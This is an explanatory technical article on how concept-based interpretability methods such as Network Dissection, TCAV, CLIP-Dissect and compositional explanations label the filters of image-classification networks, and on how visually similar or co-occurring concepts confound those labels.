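# Confounding from concept similarity in concept-based explanations of neural networks

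## How a filter is given a concept label

Concept-based explanations describe the inside of a neural network in everyday words. The network is typically an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled photographs to sort new ones into classes. It processes each photograph using thousands of small detectors called filters, and a concept-based method gives a filter the name of a colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. Usually, the method finds where the filter responds most strongly in a set of images whose regions people have labelled, then chooses the label whose regions overlap best with those places.

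Boats in photographs mostly sit on water, so a filter that responds to hulls and a filter that responds to ripples along the waterline will both activate on and around boats. Both can end up with the label "boat", which is wrong for the second filter. Water is then a confounding concept, meaning one that is correlated with the assigned concept in the labelled images and could account for the filter's score instead.

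A very similar problem has occurred in whole classifiers rather than single filters. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches, on the "boat" class of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with twenty object classes. Their average precision on boats was fairly close, at 77.20% for the network and 70.88% for the Fisher-vector classifier. But layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's score among the pixels of the image, assigned most of the network's score to the boat and most of the Fisher-vector classifier's score to the water below it. For the "horse" class, the Fisher-vector classifier relied on a line of source text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really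 Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) pasted that text onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the Fisher-vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The deep network did better in the comparison, but it still recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edge of the image.

A label such as "boat" identifies only what drives a filter, meaning the property of the image that makes it respond, so that changing the property changes the response. The filter's functional role, which is what it contributes to the network's output once it has responded, is a separate question that is easily confused with the first. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) makes the distinction explicit. According to the paper, most existing explanations approximate the function from the input to a unit's activation, where a unit is any single output channel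 of a network, including a filter. The paper treats explanations of a unit's effect on the output as a separate kind.

A unit's concept label can be a poor guide to how much the unit matters for the network's performance. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) labelled the units of a network that sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land use. In one late layer, 41.65% of the units were labelled "fishing". Deleting all of them left overall accuracy unchanged at 95.26%, and accuracy in each of the ten classes was also unchanged to two decimal places. This suggests that the "fishing" units were hardly active to begin with, in which case their label may also be noise. Units labelled "pink" and "purple", 29.74% of the layer, mattered much more. Setting neurons to zero measures how important they are for performance, but *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026)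 argues that this doesn't show whether a neuron encodes the concept in question.

### Filters and activation maps

Each filter in a convolutional layer is a small block of numbers, called weights, that the network slides across the layer's input. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the input values underneath, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position, and the grid of activations for one image is the filter's activation map. In the first layer, the input is the image's pixels, so a filter can respond only to something small, such as an edge or a patch of colour. In later layers, the input is the previous layer's activation maps. Each activation there depends on a large area of the image, called its receptive field, so a filter can respond to a wheel or a face.

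AlexNet, the 2012 network on which much of the founding work relies, has five convolutional layers with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. Each map in the fifth layer has 13 by 13 positions, so each filter there turns a photograph into 169 numbers. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the network's final answers and doesn't tie any filter to a word, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether a given filter responds to a nameable concept.

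### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for giving a filter a concept label, and much later work is modeled on it. The method treats each filter as if it outlined one kind of thing in photographs, and labels it with the kind of thing it outlines best. This requires no training, only running the images through the network.

The images come from a probe dataset, a collection of images with concept labels, which can be unrelated to the network's training images. Bau and colleagues built theirs, Broden (short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), by merging five existing collections and using a program to label every pixel with one of eleven common colour names. They merged synonymous labels and removed distinctions of position, so a left leg and a right leg are both labelled "leg". They kept only labels with at least ten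 images. Broden holds over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376, which is 179 too many, most likely because some words count in two categories. For example, "door" might be both an object and a part of a house. A figure from a later paper by Fong and Vedaldi, discussed below, is consistent with this. They left out scenes and textures and had 682 concepts, while the table's other four categories add up to 861, which is also 179 more.

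Each object, part, material or colour label comes with a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that show the concept. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels at once.

The procedure for one filter $k$ then runs as follows. First, the method records the filter's activation map $A_k(x)$ for every image $x$ in Broden and pools all the activations, from every position of every image. It sets a threshold $T_k$ such that only 0.5% of them exceed it:

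$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

A filter in AlexNet's fifth layer has about ten million activations, of which some fifty thousand lie above the threshold. Each filter has its own threshold, because a value that is high for one filter may be ordinary for another. A drawback is that every filter counts as "on" at the same small share of positions, whether it responds to something well defined or to nothing in particular. Oikarinen and colleagues found that measures using the full range of activations are somewhat better at recognising correct labels than measures that reduce activations to on and off, and they suspect that no single cutoff suits every neuron.

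The method then enlarges the 13-by-13 map to the resolution of the mask, which has tens of thousands of pixels, so that the two can be overlaid. It uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between known values with weighted averages of their neighbours. Every pixel where the enlarged map, $S_k(x)$, reaches $T_k$ becomes part of the filter's own mask, $M_k(x)$. Because the enlarged map is blurry, a response centred on the waterline in the boat example will spill onto the hull.

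Intersection over union (IoU) then scores how well the filter's mask matches the mask $L_c(x)$ of a concept $c$. It is the number of pixels that both masks cover divided by the number that at least one of them covers.

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over images before the division, so the result is one score for the whole dataset, not an average of per-image scores. Only images with at least one label from the same category as $c$ count. If $c$ is "boat", close-ups from the texture collection don't count, because nobody labeled objects in them and a missing "boat" label doesn't show that there is no boat.

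Dividing by the union penalizes labels that are too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" scores an IoU of 1, while the narrower "dog" scores 0.67 and the broader "animal" scores 0.5. Counting only how many of the images that activate the neuron contain the concept would give "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score.

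The arithmetic for the boat filter might look like this, with invented pixel counts for three images.

| Image | Filter on | Boat | Filter on and boat | Water | Filter on and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 400 | 1,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 150 |
| Open sea, small boat | 200 | 300 | 100 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Empty lake | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Sum | 700 | 1,300 | 350 | 7,500 | 350 |

The filter is on for 350 pixels of boat and 350 pixels of water, so the intersection is the same for both labels. The union is 700 + 1,300 − 350 = 1,650 for "boat", which gives an IoU of 0.21, and 700 + 7,500 − 350 = 7,850 for "water", which gives an IoU of 0.045. The IoU for "boat" is almost five times higher because water fills more of the pictures. The filter also responds to the empty lake, where there is no boat, but this adds only 100 pixels to the union for "boat".

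Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04. This cut-off is stricter than it looks because the activation threshold limits the IoU a filter can reach. If a filter is on at 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the filter is on only inside the concept. If the concept covers an eighth of the pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.04 unless the filter is more active than usual in the images used to calculate it. This puts large concepts at a disadvantage. The value 0.04 is still a convention. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many filters qualify but leave the ranking of networks stable. This stability is good support for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it is little evidence that the label on any particular filter is right.

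In the example, both concepts qualify. When several concepts qualify, the filter keeps only the one with the highest IoU as its label, so the record omits "water" and any sign that the filter might respond to several concepts. Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts assigned to at least one filter.

The labels are also limited to the concepts in Broden, so a filter that responds to something else will either score poorly or get the closest available label. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the vocabulary in an extended version of the same work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They also asked people to rate the labels, and the labels' success varied by layer.

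A layer's information might be spread over many filters, so Bau and colleagues tested whether single filters are meaningful units to label. They took the fifth layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes and randomly rotated its 256-dimensional activation space, so that each new "filter" was a blend of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it afterwards gives the same answers, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. If every direction in the space were equally easy to name, the number should have stayed about the same. The original filters therefore match more of Broden's concepts than the randomly rotated ones do.

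### Concept vectors

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, pointed out that a layer has far fewer filters than a network has concepts to tell apart, so at least some concepts must be spread over several filters. Starting from a concept rather than a filter, they learned one weight $w_k$ for each filter in the layer, so that the weighted sum of the thresholded activation maps would best reproduce the concept's segmentation mask. The weights form a concept vector, a direction in the layer's activation space that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. The comparison with single filters is fair because a single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. On held-out images, the combinations beat the best single filter on average, and for some colours by a factor of up to four. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, segmentation quality peaked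 at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

The better-known version needs no masks. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a set of pictures that show a concept, say stripes, and a set of random pictures. (Some of their sets had only 30 images.) They run both sets through the network, collect the activations of one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary which that classifier draws, pointing towards the stripes. The second step concerns the network's output. For a photograph $x$ of a zebra, they compute how much the score for "zebra" would change if the layer's activations moved slightly along the vector $v_C$:

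$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h$ is the rest of the network, up to the zebra score. The TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score is the share of zebra photographs for which this number is positive. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Unlike an IoU label, a TCAV score helps answer the second question, what the network does with a concept. It leaves open a form of the first question, whether the vector really stands for stripes.

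### Labels in free text

Masks are expensive to make, and no list of 1,197 words covers everything a network might respond to. Later methods therefore use models that connect images with language. The most widely used is CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures to place an image and a fitting text close together in one space. CLIP-Dissect (2023) replaces the human annotations with CLIP's scores for every probe image against every entry in a long list of words. It labels a unit with the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations. Other methods write a description instead of choosing a word. MILAN (2022) trained a captioning model on human descriptions of image regions, and Describe-and-Dissect gives the most strongly activating images to ready-made language models. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generated pictures from each label and measured how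 often a unit responded more strongly to them than to ordinary images. In a late layer of a standard ImageNet classifier, CLIP-Dissect, run with the 20,000 most common English words, scored 0.95 and MILAN scored 0.44, where 0.5 is chance.

### What is still in use

Network Dissection is now used mainly for evaluation. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it pioneering and lists its successors. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still counts the Broden labels in each category to evaluate the directions it finds in a network's activation space. One variant of its method produced 953 concept detectors in an Inception-v3 network. These had 208 different labels, and 763 of the detectors shared 73 object names. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a version of Network Dissection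 that replaces the human-labelled masks with the output of a segmentation model, so the concept list is no longer limited to what annotators had time to mark.

The IoU score has held up better than the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scoring measures drop, as a good measure should, when half of a concept's labels are removed and when random extra labels double their number. Only five measures, including IoU, passed both tests. They describe passing as a minimum requirement, and on neurons with a known correct label, plain correlation did better than IoU (0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

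Concept vectors remain in regular use. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) names TCAV and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations) as the established ways to audit a network for a concept. It mentions Net2Vec mostly as a way to compare networks. The paper's own method labels units using a model such as CLIP.

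Most of the new work on labelling does without concept masks, partly for a practical reason. *LINE* (2026), which labels units without training any model of its own, also covers vision transformers, a newer type of network. The layers it examines there give one number per unit rather than a map that could be compared with a mask. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) applies the CLIP-Dissect method to networks that analyse mammograms. Without masks, labels cannot be checked pixel by pixel. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) scores its labels by generating images from them and measuring the neuron's response, and by comparing the neuron's activations on real images with another vision-language model's estimate of whether the concept is present. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated images favour labels that are too narrow, because the images cover only part of what a neuron may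 respond to.

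## Similar concepts credited to the same filter

For labelling filters, two concepts are similar if pictures of them share visual features that a filter could respond to. Sheep, horses and cows all have a large, rounded, hairy body on four legs. If a filter responds to such bodies, its activations overlap with the masks of all three animals, and Network Dissection names it after whichever animal scores highest. If that is "sheep", the label is partly right, because the filter does respond to sheep, but anyone who relies on it will wrongly expect the filter to ignore cows.

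Boats and water are confused because they co-occur, whereas sheep and cows are similar enough that a labelling method would confuse them even if no photograph showed both. Photographs of boats on trailers would help to tell a boat filter from a water filter, but more photographs of sheep and cows would not make "sheep" the right label for the animal filter. That filter responds to both animals, so its label has to change.

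Some units, called polysemantic, respond to things that have nothing visible in common. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. The correct label for such a unit is a list, whereas one description ("large hairy body") covers everything the animal filter responds to.

The line between these two cases depends partly on the observer. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that a hidden concept often connects the different things a filter responds to, and that people may or may not be able to interpret it. A unit that looks polysemantic may therefore respond to a single concept that nobody has identified. Among the units that Zhou and colleagues show for GoogLeNet, another image classifier, one responds to horses and dogs, which are obviously alike. Another responds to jets and white ellipsoids, which makes sense if one pictures the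 body of an airliner.

Zhou and colleagues also found a sign that units follow visual features more closely than they follow words. They took an AlexNet trained to recognise objects, continued its training on scenes, and compared the labels of its 256 fifth-layer units before and after. The label changed for 117 units. The old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 of these cases, a similar texture in 31, and similar colours in 18, and they were similar types of object in 13. Only 8 had no clear resemblance. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls, another's from dogs to a horse, and a third's from dogs to a cow. The counts are approximate because deciding which concepts resemble each other takes some judgment.

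### One best filter for many concepts

Fong and Vedaldi measured how often concepts share a filter. For each concept in Broden, they found the single filter in each layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet that served it best, then counted how many concepts had chosen each filter. They did this for two tasks. In segmentation, which used the 682 concepts with masks, the best filter was the one with the highest IoU on a training portion of the images. In classification, which used 1,189 concepts, the task was only to tell whether a picture contained the concept. There they trained a classifier on all the filters in the layer, each averaged over the image, and picked the filter with the largest weight, ignoring its sign. (A filter could therefore win because it tends to be off when the concept is present.)

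About 15% of first-layer filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and about the same share were the best choice for at least 30 in classification. Several filters in each of the other layers also reached these numbers. In nearly every layer, a substantial portion of the filters were not the best choice for any concept.

Some of this sharing is unavoidable. Fong and Vedaldi give the average number of concepts per first-layer filter as 10.7 for segmentation and 18.6 for classification, which implies that their version of AlexNet had 64 filters there instead of the original 96. A first-layer filter that is best for 20 concepts therefore has less than twice either average. The procedure also has no minimum score, so it picks a best filter for "bus" even in a layer that can only register edges and colours, and that filter may be barely better than the next. Sharing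 in the later layers is more informative. The fifth layer has 256 filters, or about 2.7 segmentation concepts per filter, so a filter that is best for 20 concepts has more than seven times the average.

Fong and Vedaldi use filter 66 in the fifth layer to illustrate what such a filter might be doing. In the validation images of sheep, horses and cows on which it scored highest, its mask falls on the animals' torsos. They describe it as an "animal torso" filter that also helps to characterise the three species. This is a plausible guess at what the filter responds to, but it rests on a few of its highest-scoring images, and Fong and Vedaldi themselves warn against judging filters that way. For "dog" and "train", they found that the best single filter had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. They also didn't alter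 the torsos to see whether filter 66's response would change.

### How the score picks one species

To see how a filter of this kind scores on IoU, suppose there are three photographs, one each of a sheep, a cow and a horse. Each animal's body covers 2,000 pixels, and in each photograph the filter is active on 1,000 of those pixels and nowhere else.

Network Dissection scores "sheep" over all images with object labels, so all three photographs count. The filter covers 3,000 pixels and the sheep cover 2,000, with 1,000 shared, so their union is 4,000 pixels.

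$$IoU_{\text{sheep}} = \frac{1{,}000}{3{,}000 + 2{,}000 - 1{,}000} = 0.25$$

The calculation is identical for "cow" and "horse", so all three tie at 0.25, far above the 0.04 cut-off. A trivial difference can break the tie. If the filter happens to cover 1,050 pixels of the sheep instead of 1,000, "sheep" rises to 0.26, the others drop just below 0.25, and the filter is labelled a sheep detector. The number of photographs of each species matters more. With two photographs of sheep and one each of the others, "sheep" scores 0.33 and the others 0.20, although the filter treats the three species exactly alike. The label then depends on which photographs the dataset happens to contain.

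Sharing a filter lowers each concept's IoU. A filter that covered 1,000 pixels of sheep and didn't respond to other animals would score 0.5. If the filter responds equally to $n$ species, each scores $1/(n+1)$, so even with 23 species each would get 0.042 and pass the 0.04 cut-off. A high enough IoU can rule out sharing among this many species, but 0.04 can't.

Fong and Vedaldi's version of the score removes the penalty by computing the IoU for "sheep" only over images that contain sheep. This excludes the filter's responses to the cow and the horse, so the union shrinks to 2,000.

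$$IoU_{\text{sheep}} = \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 2{,}000 - 1{,}000} = 0.5$$

Each species now gets 0.5, the same as for a filter that responds only to sheep. This is reasonable for their purpose of finding the filter that best outlines a given concept where it is present, but such a score is not evidence that the filter is specific to the concept. The scoring also makes sharing more likely in their count, because responding to many animals does not lower a filter's score.

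### Near-miss labels

Labels that people wrote for the same units give an idea of how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues had three people describe each AlexNet unit from the image patches that activated it most, then had others vote on whether a given phrase fitted most of the patches. For one fourth-layer unit of a scene classifier, Network Dissection chose an object, "crosswalk", while people chose a pattern, "horizontal lines". For another unit, Network Dissection chose a pattern, "chequered", while people chose an object, "windows".

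The "chequered" label is probably due in part to Network Dissection scoring textures only on images from Broden's texture collection. If the unit responds to any regular grid, its responses to building windows elsewhere in Broden don't lower its score for "chequered". Voters rated Network Dissection's texture labels poorly in general. In the fifth layer, its labels for texture units received 39% positive votes, against 96% for the human descriptions. For object units, the figures were 75% and 90%.

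In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared automatic labels with human descriptions in more detail. They studied a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces pictures instead of classifying them, so a unit's activation helps to make part of the picture. They obtained masks by running a segmentation model on the generated pictures, and labelled units by IoU. For each of 512 units in a generator of living rooms, between five and nine people looked at the pictures with the highest activations and described the highlighted patches in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of those units a confident label, which matched the word people had used in 104 cases.

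| Automatic label | People's label | How the two relate |
|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | horizontal lines | an object and its pattern |
| chequered | windows | a pattern and an object that has it |
| ottoman | sofa | similar furniture |
| painting | picture | almost the same meaning |
| curtain | window | neighbours in a room |
| ceiling | sofa | unrelated in appearance |

Bau and colleagues describe most of the 50 mismatches in the GAN as slight shifts in specificity. That is true of "painting" and "picture", but an ottoman and a sofa are different objects, as are a curtain and the window it hangs next to. The algorithm's "ceiling" label differs from people's label for another reason. People saw only the top 20 pictures, in which the unit mostly highlighted sofas, while the algorithm counted 1,000 pictures, in which it mostly highlighted ceilings.

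They then asked new raters to judge both kinds of label. The raters accepted all 201 human labels and 149 of the 154 automatic ones. Since only 104 automatic labels matched the human word, the raters must have accepted two different words for at least 45 units. So 96% approval is good evidence that the automatic labels are roughly right, but it doesn't settle which of two similar words is correct, because a rater who sees both sofas and ottomans highlighted can honestly accept either word.

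### Logical combinations

When one word is too narrow to describe a filter, several can be combined. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula defines a mask pixel by pixel, so a pixel belongs to "sheep OR cow" if it has either label, and the IoU is computed as before. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search, which repeatedly combined the ten best formulas so far with further concepts and kept the ten best results.

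They applied this to the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, which has 512 units. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, enough to count as a detector. A three-concept formula reached 0.12 and a ten-concept formula reached 0.17. The ten-concept formula covers bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and courts for volleyball, tennis and badminton, and excludes football fields and railings. The label "bullring" therefore misses most of what the unit responds to.

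Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand, together with their ten-concept formulas. They judged 40 (31%) to be polysemantic. Another 50 had formulas whose words belong together, such as kinds of tower, and 10 had formulas that narrow a single concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 had formulas whose words don't obviously belong together, although each unit's pictures share a visual feature. One of these has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and seems from its pictures to respond to vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search combined labelled objects that have them.

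A list like "sheep OR cow OR horse" predicts the filter's responses better than "sheep" does, because it correctly includes cows. In some cases such a list is also a complete description. Oikarinen and colleagues use a pet neuron as an illustration. If "pet" were missing from the vocabulary, "dog" would score higher than "cat" because there are more pictures of dogs. "Dog OR cat" would score a perfect 1 and pick out the same pictures as "pet". "Dog OR cat" and "pet" would differ only on a new kind of picture, such as one of a pet rabbit.

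The list is less satisfactory when the listed things share a feature that the filter responds to, as in the three-species example if the driver is the torso. Suppose each torso covers 1,250 pixels, including the 1,000 where the filter is on. Suppose also that nine other photographs show people, whose torsos are the same size but leave the filter off, and that annotators have labelled everything in all twelve photographs.

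| Label | Shared pixels | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| sheep | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 |
| sheep OR cow OR horse | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.50 |
| torso | 3,000 | 15,000 | 0.20 |
| torso AND NOT person | 3,000 | 3,750 | 0.80 |

The list "sheep OR cow OR horse" scores twice as high as "sheep" alone but can't go above 0.5, even with goats and deer added, because the filter misses the same half of every body. When the same part is missed in every item on a list, there is good reason to suspect that the filter responds to an unnamed part or pattern. A correct prediction about something not on the list is also good evidence. For example, if the filter also responds to a deer, that fits "torso AND NOT person" but not "sheep OR cow OR horse". The word "torso" alone is closer to what the filter detects than "sheep" is, but it scores lower because it includes human torsos. A formula can fix this if the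 vocabulary contains the right words. Otherwise, as with vertical rails, the formula can only list the objects that contain the feature the filter responds to, and a person has to work out what that feature is.

The formula for unit 106 excludes football fields, which is interesting for the same reason. If the unit responded to sports fields in general, the formula should include them. The unit may respond to some visual feature that the other fields share and football fields lack, but the formula doesn't show what that feature is.

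Other formulas don't show whether the listed things are similar or merely found together. Three units received "sink OR toilet OR bathtub". These objects are typically white and glazed, and they are all found in bathrooms, so either a filter for shiny white surfaces or a filter for bathrooms could receive this formula.

The gain in IoU also needs some discounting. Allowing longer formulas can only raise the best score, since the short ones remain available, and a ten-concept formula may fit accidents of the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues advise evaluating an explanation on different data from the data that produced it, which matters much more for a ten-concept formula than for one word. Mu and Andreas also found that only 42% of their single-concept labels belonged to just one unit, with "pool table" naming 15 units, while 97% of three-concept formulas were unique. They take this as a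 sign that units are specialised, but some of the differences between two near-identical units' formulas could equally be noise. Mu and Andreas caution against treating the formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

Beam search may also miss the best formula. In the torso example, if ten other concepts happened to score above 0.20, the search would drop "torso" in the first round and never build "torso AND NOT person". It could still arrive at "(sheep OR cow OR horse) AND torso", which is longer but marks the same pixels. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, within the usual restrictions on how formulas are built, in a time comparable to beam search. It calculates limits on how well any extension of a formula could score and skips those that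 can't have the highest IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin found that 10–40% of earlier beam-search explanations were not the best available when the concepts overlap, meaning that some pixels have several labels. A formula needs overlapping concepts to describe a part of an animal. Sheep and cow masks don't overlap, so "sheep AND cow" is empty and "sheep AND NOT cow" is just "sheep", which leaves only OR. An optimal formula is still only the best match in the vocabulary, so a combination of unrelated concepts such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" could well be optimal.

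### Weighted sums of concepts

Logical formulas treat a filter as either on or off. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, instead predict how strongly a unit responds, by adding up concepts with weights:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$, which comes from either human labels or SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A fitting procedure chooses up to ten concepts per unit and stops when another one adds too little. This form suits similar concepts because an explanation such as 0.9 × sheep + 0.8 × cow + 0.5 × horse (invented numbers) shows that the filter responds to all three and more strongly to the first two, whereas a single label would name only sheep.

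Oikarinen and Weng cover the whole range of activations because a unit's strongest responses are a small part of what it does. In ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly, out of 50,000, account on average for only 1.5% of its effect on the network's predictions. Weaker responses can also be to different things. One ResNet-50 unit mostly responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so methods that look only at the top images miss the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng regard these as two distinct roles, though co-occurrence might also contribute, since many photographs show sled dogs. Another unit responds to different types of birds at different strengths, which looks more like a response to one feature that some species match better than others.

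To compare methods, Oikarinen and Weng predicted each unit's activation on held-out images from its explanation alone, using a second SigLIP model to judge which concepts were present. For ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.38 for the weighted sums. Because the images were held out, overfitting can't explain the difference. Single labels were at a disadvantage, though, because the methods that produced them aim to explain the highest activations. In a harder test, they replaced a unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image, on a scale where always predicting the unit's average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and Network Dissection 0.02, so even the better explanations miss most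 of the unit's effect on the loss. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the difficulty is that many neurons have no simple explanation.

This method is particularly weak on the torso problem because it reduces each concept and the filter to one number per image, which loses where in the image the filter is on. Nearly every photograph of a sheep, cow or horse contains a torso, so "torso AND NOT person" and "sheep OR cow OR horse" are true of almost the same images, and a regression can hardly tell which one fits better. The masks in the example separate them easily (0.80 against 0.50). Oikarinen and Weng mention the loss of location as a limitation and suggest using labels for image regions instead, which takes more computation.

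### Splitting the unit

DUNE divides a unit into several subunits that should each respond to one concept, whereas formulas and weighted sums leave the unit unchanged and give it a longer label. DUNE uses the fact that a unit's activation, before negative totals become zero, is a sum of weighted contributions from the previous layer. Bağcı and colleagues assume that if dogs and violins both activate a unit, they do so through different units in the previous layer.

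The method collects the image regions that activate the unit most and records the vector of contributions for each. It scales these vectors to the same length, so that only their pattern matters, and groups similar ones without fixing the number of groups in advance. Each group becomes a subunit. An incoming weight goes to the subunit whose group clearly relies on it more than the other groups do. If several groups stand out in this way, their subunits split the weight equally, and if none does, all the subunits split it equally.

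Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 from a fur unit, 3 from a string unit and 1 from a unit that is active on any background. DUNE would give the fur weight to a dog subunit, the string weight to a violin subunit, and half of the background weight to each. If the three activations on a photograph of a dog are 4, 0 and 2, the original total is 2 × 4 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 10. The dog subunit gets 9 and the violin subunit gets 1, which also adds up to 10. The divided weights always add up to the original ones, so the totals match on every image and the network's answers stay the same.

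Bağcı and colleagues tested it mainly on DINOv2, a large vision transformer. Their score for the similarity of a unit's top images rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits. A second measure, from Oikarinen and Weng, is how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over the whole dataset. It rose from 10.5 to 34.1. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Most competing methods learn an approximate rewriting of the layer's activations, and some reduce the network's accuracy by up to seven percentage points.

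DUNE splits polysemantic units into subunits, but its logic suggests that it should not split a torso filter. If sheep, cows and horses activate the filter through the same inputs, their contribution vectors point the same way and form one group. A filter that DUNE leaves unsplit even though it responds to all three species therefore probably detects one feature they share. A split is weaker evidence that a filter detects several concepts. Sheep might activate the torso filter through a wool detector, and cows and horses through a short-hair detector, in which case DUNE could produce two subunits for what most people would call one concept.

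Bağcı and colleagues restrict the method to linear layers and to convolutions that process one position at a time, so it doesn't cover AlexNet's fifth layer, whose filters combine several neighbouring positions. The method also doesn't name the subunits. They labelled their published examples by hand, and an automatic labelling method would have to choose among similar words for a subunit, just as it would for the original unit.

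## Concepts that appear together and labels that overlap

Beds and pillows look different, but most photographs of a pillow also show a bed. Two concepts co-occur when they appear in the same images more often than chance would predict. Co-occurrence misleads any labelling method that relies only on which images contain a concept. The photographs that activate a pillow filter also contain beds, headboards and often a bedside lamp, so the labels "bed", "headboard" and "bedside lamp" fit those images about as well as "pillow" does.

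Segmentation masks solve much of this problem, because a pillow and the bed under it occupy different pixels. Suppose ten bedroom photographs each show 10,000 pixels of bed and 1,000 pixels of pillow. In each, a filter is on for 800 pixels, 600 on the pillow and 200 on the bed beside it.

| Label | IoU counting images | Shared pixels per image | Union per image | IoU counting pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
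| pillow | 1 | 600 | 1,200 | 0.50 |
| bed | 1 | 200 | 10,600 | 0.02 |

Labelling methods without masks lack evidence about location. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports that its main limitation is ignoring where in the image a unit is active, which makes low-level concepts harder to detect. Free-text descriptions can also miss small parts of objects. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* shows a ResNet-50 unit that probably responds to animal ears. Its method, Describe-and-Dissect, missed the ears and produced a more general label that wrongly mentions resting.

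### Several labels on one pixel

Masks help only if the competing concepts occupy different pixels, and in Broden they often don't. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a pixel that one of Broden's source collections labels "left front cat leg". In Broden, this pixel is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". If a filter is active at this pixel, the pixel counts as overlap with all three labels and favours none of them. The winning label depends on how much of each concept the filter misses and how often it is active outside that concept.

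La Rosa and Gilpin call a pixel unique if it has exactly one label and common if it has several. An activation on a common pixel supports several concepts at once, so only an activation on a unique pixel supports one concept over all the others. In Broden, no pixel with an object label is unique, because every pixel also has a colour label.

Labels never overlap in two other datasets from their experiments, Cityscapes (street scenes, 25 concepts) and an extended version of ADE20K (847 concepts), because each pixel has at most one label. Scores on such datasets are easier to interpret, but partly because other labels that could describe the same pixels are missing. If the pixels of a red car door are labeled only "car", the method can't confuse "car" with "door" or "red", but it also can't discover that a filter responds to doors.

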